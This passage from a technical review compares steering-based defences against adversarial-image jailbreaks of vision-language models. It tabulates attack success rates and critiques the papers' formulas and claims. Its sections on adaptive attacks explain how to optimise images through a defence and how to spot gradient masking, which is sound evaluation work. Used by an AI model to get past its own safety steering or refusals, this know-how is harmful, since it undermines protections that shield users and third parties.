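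| Defence | Jailbreak success, MiniGPT-4 | Jailbreak success, Qwen2-VL | Jailbreak success, LLaVA-1.5 | Toxicity score, MiniGPT-4 | Toxicity score, Qwen2-VL | Toxicity score, LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.55% | 67.27% | 51.82% | 39.73 | 50.50 | 83.70 |
| Self-reminder | 35.45% | 50.00% | 28.18% | 38.97 | 30.47 | 83.92 |
| JailGuard | 30.00% | 19.09% | 23.64% | 16.51 | 29.37 | 77.60 |
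| ECSO | 40.91% | 30.00% | 24.55% | 34.59 | 50.09 | 73.77 |
| Steering, refusals (text) | 20.00% | 29.09% | 23.64% | 25.76 | 46.14 | 66.72 |
| Steering, jailbreaks (text) | 33.64% | 68.18% | 23.64% | 19.73 | 66.74 | 52.61 |
| ASTRA | 9.09% | 6.06% | 4.55% | 11.30 | 15.52 | 36.02 |

ASTRA has the best figure in every column. With ASTRA, the jailbreak success rates on MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5 are also well below those for ordinary photographs without a defence (24.55% and 13.64%), so it must be suppressing some harmful answers that the attack didn't cause.

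ASTRA's lead over JailGuard is smaller at larger perturbation budgets. On Qwen2-VL's jailbreak prompts, ASTRA beats JailGuard by 13 points at 16/255 and by less than 4 at 64/255. With an unconstrained budget, both defences leave an attack success rate of 15.45%, though ASTRA is still about nine times as fast.

In the unconstrained toxicity test on Qwen2-VL, ASTRA's score is 0.07, although the same model scores 38.52 with ordinary photographs. A model that still continued the offensive sentences, even politely, would probably score higher than 0.07. Some published examples suggest that steering can make the model give irrelevant answers instead. Defended LLaVA-1.5 responds to a request for help with a financial crime by describing the lizard in the picture, and defended MiniGPT-4 responds that the image isn't showing up. A judge rightly counts both harmless answers as failed attacks, but neither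 is a refusal. A low rate may therefore mean that steering has stopped the model from responding properly to requests. Testers can only find this out by reading some of the answers.

### Which parts of ASTRA do the work

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method and repeated the jailbreak test on Qwen2-VL:

| Steering vector | Calibrated? | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
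| Random noise | Yes | 64.55% | 67.27% | 69.09% | 76.36% |
| Whole image | No | 60.91% | 44.55% | 63.64% | 75.45% |
| Selected tokens | No | 50.00% | 24.55% | 51.82% | 72.73% |
| Whole image | Yes | 46.82% | 47.28% | 42.73% | 22.73% |
| Selected tokens | Yes | 6.06% | 5.00% | 18.18% | 15.45% |

The random vector has almost no effect, which is good evidence that ASTRA depends on the direction of steering and doesn't work simply by disturbing the model. At 16/255, neither token selection nor calibration is very effective without the other. In the unconstrained test, calibration accounts for nearly all of the defence's effect, perhaps because a heavily altered image contains little besides the attack, so there is less to separate.

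### MI-FGSM and Auto-PGD images

To see whether the defence carries over to other attacks, Wang and colleagues used the JailbreakBench test described earlier, with its 12 pictures and 55 instructions, and attacked the pictures with Auto-PGD and MI-FGSM as well as PGD. The steering vectors came from the earlier PGD images at 16/255. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | Attack | No defence, 16/255 | ASTRA, 16/255 | No defence, 32/255 | ASTRA, 32/255 |
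|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | PGD | 70.91% | 5.45% | 78.18% | 12.73% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Auto-PGD | 74.55% | 5.45% | 76.36% | 10.91% |
| MiniGPT-4 | MI-FGSM | 78.18% | 16.37% | 79.09% | 13.64% |
| Qwen2-VL | PGD | 74.55% | 21.82% | 80.00% | 14.55% |
| Qwen2-VL | Auto-PGD | 76.37% | 15.76% | 77.57% | 15.76% |
| Qwen2-VL | MI-FGSM | 80.00% | 18.18% | 78.18% | 18.18% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | PGD | 69.09% | 1.82% | 74.55% | 1.82% |
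| LLaVA-1.5 | Auto-PGD | 80.60% | 1.21% | 90.30% | 0.61% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | MI-FGSM | 87.28% | 0.00% | 89.09% | 0.00% |

Wang and colleagues don't say outright which model they optimised the images on, and the meaning of these rates depends on it. They list separate PGD settings for each of the three models, and they describe an attack on the defended model only as a separate test with its own 30 images. They most likely made the images in this table on each undefended model, which would make all three attacks fixed attacks.

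On that reading, the columns without a defence are a white-box comparison of the three methods on refusals, which the classifier studies could not provide. At 16/255, MI-FGSM did best on all three models. It beat PGD by 18 points on LLaVA-1.5, or ten of the 55 instructions, but by only three instructions on Qwen2-VL. At 32/255, PGD did best on Qwen2-VL and Auto-PGD did best on LLaVA-1.5. Momentum may help more against refusals than against classifiers, but one set of 12 pictures is weak evidence for that.

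With ASTRA in place, no attack is consistently the strongest. On MiniGPT-4 at 16/255, the MI-FGSM images still worked for nine instructions and the PGD images for three, but at 32/255 the two attacks did almost equally well. On LLaVA-1.5, none of the MI-FGSM images worked, but this doesn't show that other images would fail.

With the defence in place, PGD attacks on Qwen2-VL still succeed 21.82% of the time in this test, compared with 6.06% in the main one. The main test is easier for the defence, so a developer who quoted the lower figure would be reporting the easier test.

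ASTRA also helped less against some attacks that don't alter pixels. On Qwen2-VL, it reduced the success rate of images showing only written text from 38.75% to 33.75%, and that of images combining text with a generated scene from 61.25% to 40.00%. A text-only attack still succeeded on 30.91% of the instructions, down from 81.82%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector captures a harmful direction common to all jailbreaks, but this would not by itself explain why images of written text succeeded almost as often with ASTRA as without it.

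### SPO-VLM: training the steering vector

ASTRA computes its vector once, without testing whether a slightly different one would work better. SPO-VLM, the defence by Wu and colleagues, trains the vector while keeping the model's weights frozen.

The first stage computes one vector for each of three sets of prompts (RealToxicityPrompts, AdvBench and Anthropic's red-team data). Each vector is the difference between the average activations for two contrasting groups of instructions. The starting vector is the sum of the three, weighted 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4.

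The second stage improves this vector with reinforcement learning, using pairs of a wanted answer r_T and an unwanted answer r_O. It measures how the vector v changes the probability of each:

ρ = p(r_T | h + v) / p(r_T | h) − p(r_O | h + v) / p(r_O | h)

If the vector makes the wanted answer 1.5 times as likely and the unwanted one 0.4 times as likely, ρ is 1.1. Training raises ρ when the reward is better than expected. The reward has two parts, one for low toxicity and one for keeping descriptions faithful to the image:

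R = 2 · [exp(−β · toxicity) − 0.5] − cos(image, caption)

The printed formulas can't be exactly what Wu and colleagues ran. Training maximises R, so the minus sign before the cosine would reward captions that don't match the image, the opposite of the stated aim. The training rule also limits ρ to a narrow range around 1, which suits an ordinary ratio of probabilities because that ratio equals 1 when the model hasn't changed. But ρ as printed equals 1 − 1 = 0 for an unchanged model. The code, if it becomes available, would be a more reliable basis for rebuilding the defence.

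Wu and colleagues compare the result with their own run of ASTRA:

| Model | Defence | Toxicity score | AdvBench success | Anthropic success | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | None | 38.18 | 19.19% | 73.50% | 32.58 |
| MiniGPT-4 | ASTRA | 10.21 | 5.93% | 4.87% | 17.70 |
| MiniGPT-4 | SPO-VLM | 9.28 | 4.77% | 3.21% | 31.11 |
| Qwen2-VL | None | 30.65 | 75.00% | 55.17% | 49.13 |
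| Qwen2-VL | ASTRA | 14.18 | 7.69% | 5.17% | 48.66 |
| Qwen2-VL | SPO-VLM | 11.54 | 6.38% | 4.48% | 49.80 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 85.74 | 36.80% | 74.00% | 28.60 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | ASTRA | 81.44 | 5.76% | 24.13% | 14.90 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | SPO-VLM | 50.37 | 4.39% | 12.18% | 20.19 |

SPO-VLM has lower toxicity and attack success than ASTRA in every comparison, but most of the differences are small. Wu and colleagues report that its toxicity score is 11.55 points lower on average. Nearly all of that average comes from LLaVA-1.5, where the difference is 31 points, compared with 1 and 3 points on the other two models.

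That LLaVA-1.5 result depends on how well they reproduced ASTRA. With their version, the toxicity score is 81.44, whereas Wang and colleagues report between 25.10 and 43.13 for the same model, depending on the budget. SPO-VLM's 50.37 is worse than any of those scores. The two tests differ, so this doesn't settle which defence is better, but it suggests that the comparison understates how well ASTRA can perform.

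It is also unclear how much ASTRA reduces a model's usefulness. Wu and colleagues conclude that it badly damages visual understanding, because it roughly halved the MM-Vet scores of MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5 in their tests. Wang and colleagues found almost no loss on either model. Even without the defence, MiniGPT-4 scored 32.58 in one paper and 19.40 in the other, so the two groups must have run MM-Vet differently. But the Qwen2-VL scores in the two papers match to two decimal places, and Wu and colleagues may have copied them.

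SPO-VLM also has side effects. LLaVA-1.5's MM-Vet score falls by 29%, and MiniGPT-4's MME score falls by 21%. Wu and colleagues also tested the first stage alone on Qwen2-VL. It reduced the attack success rate on AdvBench from 75.00% to 10.96%, and second-stage training reduced it further to 6.38%. The second stage did more for toxicity, where the reward helps it most directly, lowering the score from 20.97 to 11.54.

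### Null-space steering: protecting harmless inputs by construction

Zhu and colleagues set out to guarantee what ASTRA's max term only encourages, namely that steering leaves harmless inputs alone. Their defence, NullSteer, collects activations from harmless inputs in a matrix H_b and computes a projection P that sends all of them to zero. It then updates each activation by

h′ = h + λ · M · P · h

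where M is a learned matrix and λ is the strength. If the harmless activations all lie along the first of two coordinates, P deletes the first coordinate and keeps the second. A harmless activation of (3, 0) becomes (0, 0), so M has nothing to act on and the update is zero. A harmful activation of (3, 2) becomes (0, 2), and M turns this into a push towards refusal.

The guarantee is exact only for the collected activations and their linear combinations. Zhu and colleagues report that usefulness levels off at about 8 harmless activations. If these are single activations, they span at most 8 dimensions of a space with thousands, and the activation from a new harmless question will usually lie partly outside that span. The good utility scores would then be an experimental finding that the theorem does little to explain.

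The matrix M comes from a regression on harmful activations H_m, which minimises

‖M P H_m − R‖² + a · ‖M P‖² + b · ‖M P H_m − V‖²

The first term pulls the update towards target refusal activations R, and the second keeps it small. V contains differences like ASTRA's, between the activations for an adversarial image and for its masked version. Zhu and colleagues describe the third term as suppressing these harmful directions. As printed, though, that term is smallest when the update equals V, and the defence adds the update to the activation. Their code presumably has the opposite sign somewhere. Their printed solution doesn't minimise the printed objective either, so the formulas may not match what they tested.

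NullSteer's figures are lower than ASTRA's in all 24 cells of the main results. On the jailbreak prompts at 16/255, the attack success rate with NullSteer is 7.62% on MiniGPT-4 (9.09% with ASTRA), 4.21% on Qwen2-VL (6.06%) and 3.18% on LLaVA-1.5 (4.55%). The two defences never differ by more than 2.5 points in the jailbreak cells, which is fewer than 3 of 110 prompts. A single run on 110 prompts can give 7.27% (8 prompts) or 8.18% (9 prompts) but nothing in between, so 7.62% must be an average over several runs or come from a different number of prompts.

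With NullSteer, MI-FGSM images at 16/255 have success rates of 14.21% on MiniGPT-4, 16.83% on Qwen2-VL and 0.00% on LLaVA-1.5. At 32/255, the rates are 12.71%, 17.28% and 0.00%. For Auto-PGD at 16/255, they are 4.65%, 14.28% and 1.00%. Most of these rates differ from ASTRA's by the equivalent of about one instruction or less. The baseline rows again match those of Wang and colleagues exactly.

Some claims overstate the results in the tables. Zhu and colleagues state that NullSteer has consistently lower success rates across structured, perturbed and text-only attacks, but on MiniGPT-4, 11.57% of attacks with written text in the picture succeed against NullSteer, compared with 11.25% against ASTRA. They also write that attack success typically stays above 50% with self-reminder, JailGuard and ECSO, but in their main table this is true of only one cell in 36.

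### CARE: removing a whole subspace

Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, first looked for the best place to intervene. They blocked layers of two newer models and measured how the attack success rate changed. It rose most when they blocked layers 12 to 14 of Qwen2.5-VL or layers 16 to 18 of LLaVA-OneVision, which suggests that these layers help the models refuse. Within these layers, the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, mattered more than the attention part, which combines information from different tokens.

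Their defence, CARE, edits the output of that feed-forward part. It picks out the most relevant eighth of the tokens for harmful and harmless inputs and computes how their activations vary. If C_m and C_b are the covariance matrices for harmful and harmless inputs, CARE looks for directions u that solve

C_m u = λ C_b u

The ratio λ is the variance along u for harmful inputs divided by the variance for harmless ones, so a direction with variances of 8 and 2 has λ = 4. CARE takes the 256 directions with the largest ratios as the columns of a matrix U, removes them from the activation with the operator I − UUᵀ, and partly replaces what it removed with a typical harmless activation. It does this separately for image tokens and text tokens, then blends the results.

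The proof given for CARE doesn't support the defence as described. The operator I − UUᵀ removes a direction completely only if the columns of U have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, but CARE scales them by the harmless variance. In one dimension, a harmless variance of 4 gives u = 0.5, and the operator multiplies the component by 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so most of it remains. A variance of 0.25 gives u = 2 and a factor of −3, which reverses the component and triples it. The code may well rescale the columns to correct this. Fu and colleagues also claim to prove that the operation shrinks the harmful part by a factor of at least 1 − λ. For any direction with λ above 1, which is the kind CARE is designed to find, that bound would make a squared length negative.

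The experiments have to carry the argument, then. These are the jailbreak success rates for all three attacks at the smallest budget and with no limit:

| Model | Attack | None, 16/255 | ASTRA, 16/255 | CARE, 16/255 | None, unconstrained | ASTRA, unconstrained | CARE, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | PGD | 69.65% | 7.13% | 6.43% | 75.13% | 14.37% | 10.31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Auto-PGD | 60.63% | 17.54% | 11.17% | 69.37% | 9.47% | 3.31% |
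| Qwen2.5-VL | MI-FGSM | 76.66% | 21.25% | 14.94% | 86.50% | 16.67% | 10.11% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | PGD | 62.98% | 20.55% | 17.35% | 67.37% | 16.12% | 13.94% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Auto-PGD | 63.18% | 13.30% | 10.75% | 72.11% | 7.26% | 6.37% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | MI-FGSM | 83.15% | 24.45% | 11.47% | 88.60% | 19.36% | 8.03% |

CARE does better than ASTRA in every row, with the largest gap against MI-FGSM. The MI-FGSM results at the two middle budgets are similar. With CARE, the attack success rate is 14.33% at 32/255 and 12.31% at 64/255 on Qwen2.5-VL, and 10.64% and 11.03% on LLaVA-OneVision.

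Fu and colleagues write that CARE has the lowest attack success rates "across all benchmarks". That holds for the two collections of ready-made attacks they tested, JailBreakV and MM-SafetyBench, and for all the jailbreak results with PGD. It doesn't hold for the toxicity set-up on Qwen2.5-VL, where ASTRA is lower under PGD at three of the four budgets:

| Defence on Qwen2.5-VL, toxicity set-up, PGD | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | Unconstrained |
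|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTRA | 13.32 | 7.13 | 3.38 | 1.53 |
| SPO-VLM | 10.67 | 15.53 | 17.06 | 3.26 |
| CARE | 14.13 | 5.54 | 4.60 | 2.37 |

At 16/255, SPO-VLM beats both. ASTRA is also lower in two Auto-PGD toxicity results on LLaVA-OneVision. Fu and colleagues label the toxicity columns as attack success rates and name only the HarmBench classifier as a judge, so these numbers may not be comparable with the Detoxify scores in the other papers. (The paper's tables also disagree with each other in places.)

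How the success rates change with the budget is more informative than the ranking. Without a defence, every attack succeeds more often with no limit than at 16/255. With CARE or ASTRA, five of the six attacks succeed less often with no limit. A larger budget shouldn't weaken a competent search against the defended model, but it can weaken fixed images, because heavier changes may leave a stronger trace of the pattern that the defence removes. These results are consistent with fixed images, though Fu and colleagues don't state which model they made the images on.

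They conclude from the Auto-PGD and MI-FGSM results that even stronger attacks can't seriously compromise the defence. That conclusion doesn't follow if the images were fixed, because the stronger attacks were then aimed only at the undefended model.

CARE reduces usefulness more than the ASTRA paper reports for ASTRA. MM-Vet scores fell by about 6% on Qwen2.5-VL and 3% on LLaVA-OneVision. Refusals rose from 15.09% to 21.9% on a set of harmless prompts that look suspicious, although they stayed at or below 2.5% on ordinary benchmarks. In a control where CARE removed random directions, the jailbreak rate for attacks at 64/255 was 73.10%, compared with 73.18% without a defence, which shows that the choice of directions matters, as it does for ASTRA.

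### Who attacked the defended model

Two of the four papers report an adaptive attack. Wang and colleagues ran one on all three of their models, giving the attacker the steering vector, the calibration activation and the strength α. Zhu and colleagues report adaptive attack results for NullSteer only on MiniGPT-4, where new images at 64/255 succeeded in 19.3% of cases, compared with 13.58% for fixed ones. They report none for Qwen2-VL, the model on which an adaptive attack undid most of ASTRA's protection against jailbreaks.

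Neither Wu et al. nor Fu et al. report an adaptive attack. Such an attack was technically possible, because both defences consist of additions and matrix products, and gradients pass through these as easily as through the rest of the model.

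## Attacking the defended model

When Wang and colleagues made new images against ASTRA, their own steering defence, the attack success rate on Qwen2-VL rose from 6.06% to 58.16%. The model, defence and budget were the same in both tests, and only the images differed.

### Why a fixed attack gives only a lower bound

Let A(x′) be the attack success rate on the defended model with the image x′. A claim of robustness is about the worst case, which is the largest A(x′) for any image within the budget. A fixed attack takes the image it found on the undefended model, x_fixed, and measures A there. The budget permits that image, so

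A(x_fixed) ≤ max A(x′)

The inequality doesn't limit the gap between the two sides. Suppose the budget permitted only three images:

| Image | Success without the defence | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 5% |
| Q | 65% | 60% |
| R | 40% | 35% |

A fixed attack produces image P, which succeeds 5% of the time against the defended model. The worst-case success rate is 60%, from another image that was nearly as effective as P before the defence was added.

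Gaps like this are likely because developers often build a defence from images like P. ASTRA computes its harmful direction from 16 images made with the same attack as the main test images. An attacker gains nothing by avoiding that direction on the undefended model. Once the defence subtracts it, the attacker needs images that produce harmful answers in some other way, and only a search on the defended model selects for such images.

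An adaptive attack also gives a lower bound on how often an attack can succeed, since its search may miss the best image. A tester who has run both attacks should therefore report the higher success rate. If there are results for each prompt, the tester can do better by counting every prompt on which either attack succeeded.

### What an adaptive test has to include

The attacker in an adaptive test should know everything about the model and the defence except the outcomes of random choices the defence makes as it runs. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) applied this rule to the defences they tested in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. A developer who hides the defence's strength or its final filter from the attacker is running a weaker test.

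The attack should also optimise through the whole defence where possible, especially any step that processes the image before the model receives it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) give this advice in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, after retesting thirteen defences, nearly all of them for image classifiers.

A tester attacking ASTRA can easily optimise against the undefended model while believing the attack is adaptive. ASTRA steers only newly generated tokens, but the attack's objective J scores an example answer that the tester has already written, and the software may treat those tokens as input and leave them unsteered. To check for this, the tester can compute J for one adversarial image with steering on and off. If the two values are identical, the steering probably isn't part of the objective. Wang and colleagues seem to have optimised their images with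 the steering applied, at least on Qwen2-VL, since otherwise the images would have done about as badly as the fixed ones.

The objective also has to reflect what counts as success. Suppose a defence checks each answer and blocks the ones it finds harmful. An attack then succeeds only if the model writes a harmful answer and the check lets it through:

| Image | Model writes a harmful answer | Check lets that answer through | Attack succeeds |
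|---|---|---|---|
| C | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| D | 50% | 60% | 30% |

An attack that maximises only the first column selects C, and the tester reports 8%. More steps won't help, because C is the best image by that measure. Tramèr and colleagues call such an objective inconsistent because even a perfect search for its maximum can produce a failed attack. They found this problem in many evaluations and consider it deeper than the problem of an objective being hard to optimise.

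They also found that researchers often reuse an "adaptive" attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Their own attacks were always simpler than those in the original papers. They started with plain gradient steps on a suitable objective and added complications only when that failed, partly because it is easier to work out why a simple attack fails. They conclude that adaptive testing can't be automated, since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. A reader judging a paper should therefore look for a description of what the attack optimised and what else the authors tried, because the label "adaptive" alone is little evidence of a good search.

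### ASTRA's adaptive results

For the adaptive test, Wang and colleagues used PGD to make 30 new images against the defended model, with full knowledge of the defence. The last column of this table is the share of the apparent reduction that survives:

share = (undefended − adaptive) / (undefended − fixed)

| Model, jailbreak set-up | Budget | Undefended | ASTRA, fixed attack | ASTRA, adaptive attack | Reduction that survives |
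|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 16/255 | 44.55% | 9.09% | 13.64% | 87% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 32/255 | 47.27% | 13.18% | 13.64% | 99% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 64/255 | 49.09% | 15.46% | 24.55% | 73% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Unconstrained | 53.64% | 9.09% | 22.73% | 69% |
| Qwen2-VL | 16/255 | 67.27% | 6.06% | 58.16% | 15% |
| Qwen2-VL | 32/255 | 70.46% | 5.00% | 60.00% | 16% |
| Qwen2-VL | 64/255 | 71.82% | 18.18% | 59.09% | 24% |
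| Qwen2-VL | Unconstrained | 76.36% | 15.45% | 69.09% | 12% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 16/255 | 51.82% | 4.55% | 30.00% | 46% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 32/255 | 56.36% | 10.91% | 34.55% | 48% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 64/255 | 55.45% | 13.64% | 32.73% | 54% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Unconstrained | 53.64% | 12.43% | 32.73% | 51% |

At a perturbation budget of 16/255, undefended Qwen2-VL gave harmful answers to 74 of the 110 prompts. With ASTRA, it did so for about 7 under the fixed attack and 64 under the adaptive one. Against the adaptive attack, ASTRA prevented roughly ten harmful answers, and chance could account for part of that difference. The results at the other budgets are similar, so the result was not specific to one set of images.

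On LLaVA-1.5, ASTRA keeps about half of its reduction in attack success under the adaptive attack. It is clearly useful there, but the attack still succeeds on 30.00% of the prompts, more than twice the undefended model's rate with ordinary photographs (13.64%).

ASTRA does best on MiniGPT-4. At 16/255, even the adaptive rate is below the 24.55% that the undefended model reaches with ordinary photographs. Either the defence works well on this model or the search did badly, and the table doesn't give enough information to tell which. Wang and colleagues don't explain why the three models differ so much, but MiniGPT-4 turns an image into only 32 tokens, which may leave an attacker fewer ways around the steering.

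The models rank differently on toxicity. About 59% to 87% of the reduction in toxicity remains on Qwen2-VL and 68% to 85% on MiniGPT-4, but only 29% to 49% on LLaVA-1.5. On Qwen2-VL, ASTRA therefore does well on toxicity but badly on the jailbreak results, which measure compliance with harmful instructions and so are the relevant ones for a claim about refusals.

Wang and colleagues conclude that ASTRA provides robust protection "in most cases". All 24 adaptive results, counting both set-ups, are below the undefended ones, and more than half the reduction remains in 14 of them, so "most" is accurate by either measure. But the exceptions include all four jailbreak results on Qwen2-VL, the newest of the three models and the only one that refused every harmful instruction when shown an ordinary photograph. A summary across models therefore obscures the failure on the model where the attack had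 the most refusals to overcome.

The adaptive rate should not be compared with other defences' rates under a fixed attack. On Qwen2-VL at 16/255, the rate was 58.16% for ASTRA and 19.09% for JailGuard, but ASTRA faced a harder test because Wang and colleagues made new images against it and not against JailGuard.

### Is the informed attacker unrealistic?

Wang and colleagues describe the adaptive setting as "strong (often unrealistic)". This description has some merit, because a customer of a hosted service normally can't see the weights or the steering vector, and a developer can keep both secret.

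But the fixed attack also needs the weights. It represents an attacker who can compute gradients through the whole model but doesn't know about the defence or ignores it, which is hardly more realistic than an attacker who reads the paper describing the defence. If secrecy is the reason to set the adaptive result aside, it is also a reason to doubt that the fixed result applies to real attackers.

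Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave out the steering. Qi and colleagues likewise point out that purifying images and filtering answers can protect a service but not a model that the attacker controls. For such an attacker, the undefended rate of 67.27% is the relevant one.

The hardest case to judge is a service that combines a public model with a secret steering vector. An attacker could compute gradients through the public model and try to build a similar vector. Wang and colleagues report that the performance of their defence on LLaVA-1.5 levels off quickly as they add images, so a modest number is enough to build the defence. The success rate of an attack using an approximate vector is unknown. It might be only slightly higher than the fixed attack's or nearly as high as the adaptive attack's, and those two rates are 52 points apart on Qwen2-VL at 16/255.

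The adaptive test is useful even if no such attacker exists, because it shows whether the defence removed the model's weakness or only stopped one set of images. On Qwen2-VL, the defence mostly just stopped one set of images.

### Signs that an attack has failed for the wrong reason

A low adaptive success rate may mean that harmful images are rare, or that the search had trouble finding them. One cause of such trouble is gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues studied defences whose design causes it, and distinguish three kinds of gradient problem. Several defences for vision-language models have parts that could cause them:

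- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. JailGuard's rounding of colours has this effect.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next. Random rotation has this effect, and so does the noise that purification adds.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use after many repeated steps. CIDER's 350 rounds of denoising are an obvious candidate.

ASTRA has none of these by design, which helps explain why ordinary PGD was enough to defeat it on Qwen2-VL.

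Athalye and colleagues also list five results that should make a tester suspicious:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterated one.
- An attack without gradients does better than one with them.
- An attack with no limit on the budget succeeds less than 100% of the time.
- Random sampling finds harmful images where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

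These signs may not cover every case of gradient masking. They were also designed for image classifiers, and some need care when applied to refusals.

#### Success that falls as the budget grows

A larger perturbation budget allows every image that a smaller one allows, so the worst-case attack success rate against a given defence can't fall as the budget grows. If the measured success rate falls by more than chance would explain, the attack at the larger budget missed successful images that were within the smaller budget.

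ASTRA's toxicity scores on Qwen2-VL under the fixed attack fall as the perturbation budget grows, from 15.52 at 16/255 to 5.45, 2.39 and then 0.07 with no limit. The fixed attack doesn't compute gradients through the defence, so masked gradients can't explain the fall. Larger perturbations may give the steering more to remove, as with CARE. Wang and colleagues also rebuilt the steering vector for each budget, so the four scores come from slightly different defences.

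The 0.07 figure is a poor measure of protection against an attacker with no perturbation limit, because that attacker can also use an image made at 16/255. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the vector built from unconstrained images "does not work quite well" against images made at the three limited budgets.

The adaptive toxicity scores on Qwen2-VL fall too, from 24.56 and 24.21 at the two smaller budgets to 9.27 at 64/255 and 11.60 with no limit. This time the attack did optimise through the defence, so the fall is a better reason to suspect a poor search. The rebuilt vectors could still explain it, if those for the larger budgets are stronger. Testing the adaptive images made at 16/255 against the defence built for 64/255 would help to settle this. If they score well above 9.27, the search at 64/255 was poor. Adaptive jailbreak success on the same model rises from 58.16% to 69.09% over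 the same budgets, so this warning applies only to the toxicity result.

Qi and colleagues tested DiffPure, which purifies images with a diffusion model, without the complication of rebuilt defences. They tried three noise levels on MiniGPT-4, using the same fixed images each time. They measured the percentage of answers with at least one toxic attribute, according to Perspective API, an online toxicity classifier. With an ordinary image and no purification, it was 34.8%.

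| Attack budget | No purification | DiffPure, least noise | DiffPure, medium noise | DiffPure, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6 | 49.8 | 37.5 | 48.1 |
| 32/255 | 59.4 | 48.8 | 32.7 | 36.1 |
| 64/255 | 67.2 | 29.9 | 37.1 | 39.3 |
| Unconstrained | 66.0 | 33.8 | 32.8 | 31.0 |

With the same purifier at its lowest noise level, 49.8% of answers are toxic under the attack limited to 16/255, but only 33.8% are under the unconstrained attack. An unconstrained attacker could have used the image from the limited attack, so the worst case with no limit is about 50% or higher, apart from sampling error, which is at least 16 points above the measured 33.8%. Qi and colleagues report that purification reduces toxicity to about the level of an ordinary image. This is true for the heavily altered images, but at the smallest budget, toxicity stays well above that level at two of the three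 noise levels. They also warn that the defence may falter against adaptive attacks.

#### Unconstrained attacks that stay below 100%

Wang and colleagues' unconstrained attack succeeds on 53.64% of the jailbreak prompts on undefended MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, and on 76.36% on undefended Qwen2-VL. On the first two models, it fails on nearly half the prompts even with no defence to mask anything. A defence added to either model can hardly get full credit for the prompts on which the attack then fails.

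Athalye and colleagues reason that, with no limit on changes to the image, someone attacking an image classifier can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. A vision-language model also receives a written prompt, which the attacker in these tests leaves unchanged. A model that ignored images completely would be immune to image attacks, however much the attacker changed the image, so an image that overcomes the model's refusal is not guaranteed to exist for every prompt.

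The tests also lower the rate by using each image on prompts that the attack did not optimise it for. On Qi and colleagues' 1,225 sentence openings, the unconstrained image for MiniGPT-4 scores 66.0% and the one at 64/255 scores 67.2%, which is essentially the same result. Both scores probably reflect how well an image made from a small set of sentences transfers to new prompts, and a larger budget does little to improve that.

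Some evidence suggests that better attacks were available. When Wang and colleagues optimised images on the same 55 instructions they tested, MI-FGSM succeeded on 87.28% of them against undefended LLaVA-1.5, even with pixel changes limited to 16/255. The main test used different pictures and instructions, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but image attacks can clearly do better against this model than the 53.64% reached in that test with no limit.

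An attack's success also depends on the text the image is optimised to produce. *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* found that images optimised to continue openly toxic text lose much of their effect on harmful requests phrased in neutral language. It classed 71.4% of the RealToxicityPrompts openings it used as openly toxic, compared with 1.5% of AdvBench. An evaluator who optimises images on toxic text and tests them on politely worded requests may therefore get a low attack success rate whether or not the model is defended. Reporting the success rate of the same images on the undefended model shows whether this has happened.

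#### Searches without gradients that beat gradients

An attacker who has the gradient can also run a search that doesn't use it. If that search does better, the gradient attack could have been stronger.

*Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* seems to offer an example, but its tables need some checking first. It compares a gradient-free search with Qi and colleagues' white-box attack, whose results appear in brackets in its main toxicity table. For MiniGPT-4, 53 of the 56 bracketed averages match those Qi and colleagues published in 2023, so they were almost certainly copied from there, with a few errors. In other tables, brackets show the increase over an ordinary image, so comparing bracketed figures between those tables and the main one would mean comparing a difference with a rate.

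These are the best results across all budgets, again given as the percentage of answers with at least one toxic attribute. The LLaVA here is an earlier version built on Llama-2.

| Model, no defence | Ordinary image | Best result without gradients | Best white-box result (Qi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 9.2 | 61.4 | 52.3 |
| InstructBLIP | 34.2 | 64.0 | 61.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 34.8 | 54.1 | 67.2 |

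On LLaVA, the gradient-free search beats the white-box attack by 9 points, which suggests that the white-box attack was weak. However, the search ran for 50,000 iterations, compared with 5,000 for the white-box attack, so part of its lead may come from running longer.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that the study apparently didn't rerun the control. Its figures for ordinary images also match Qi and colleagues', down to the margins of error for MiniGPT-4. The models' settings or the online classifier may have changed since 2023. On LLaVA, the new attack scores between 60.1 and 61.4 at every budget, and images made on the two other models score about the same. Such steady results might mean that the attack is unusually general, or that this copy of LLaVA produced more toxic text with any image. Until someone reruns the ordinary image to distinguish the two, the LLaVA result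 is weak evidence that a gradient attack failed.

For a defended model, the tester should run both kinds of search in the same session, with the same prompts and judge, and include an ordinary image.

#### Single steps and random sampling

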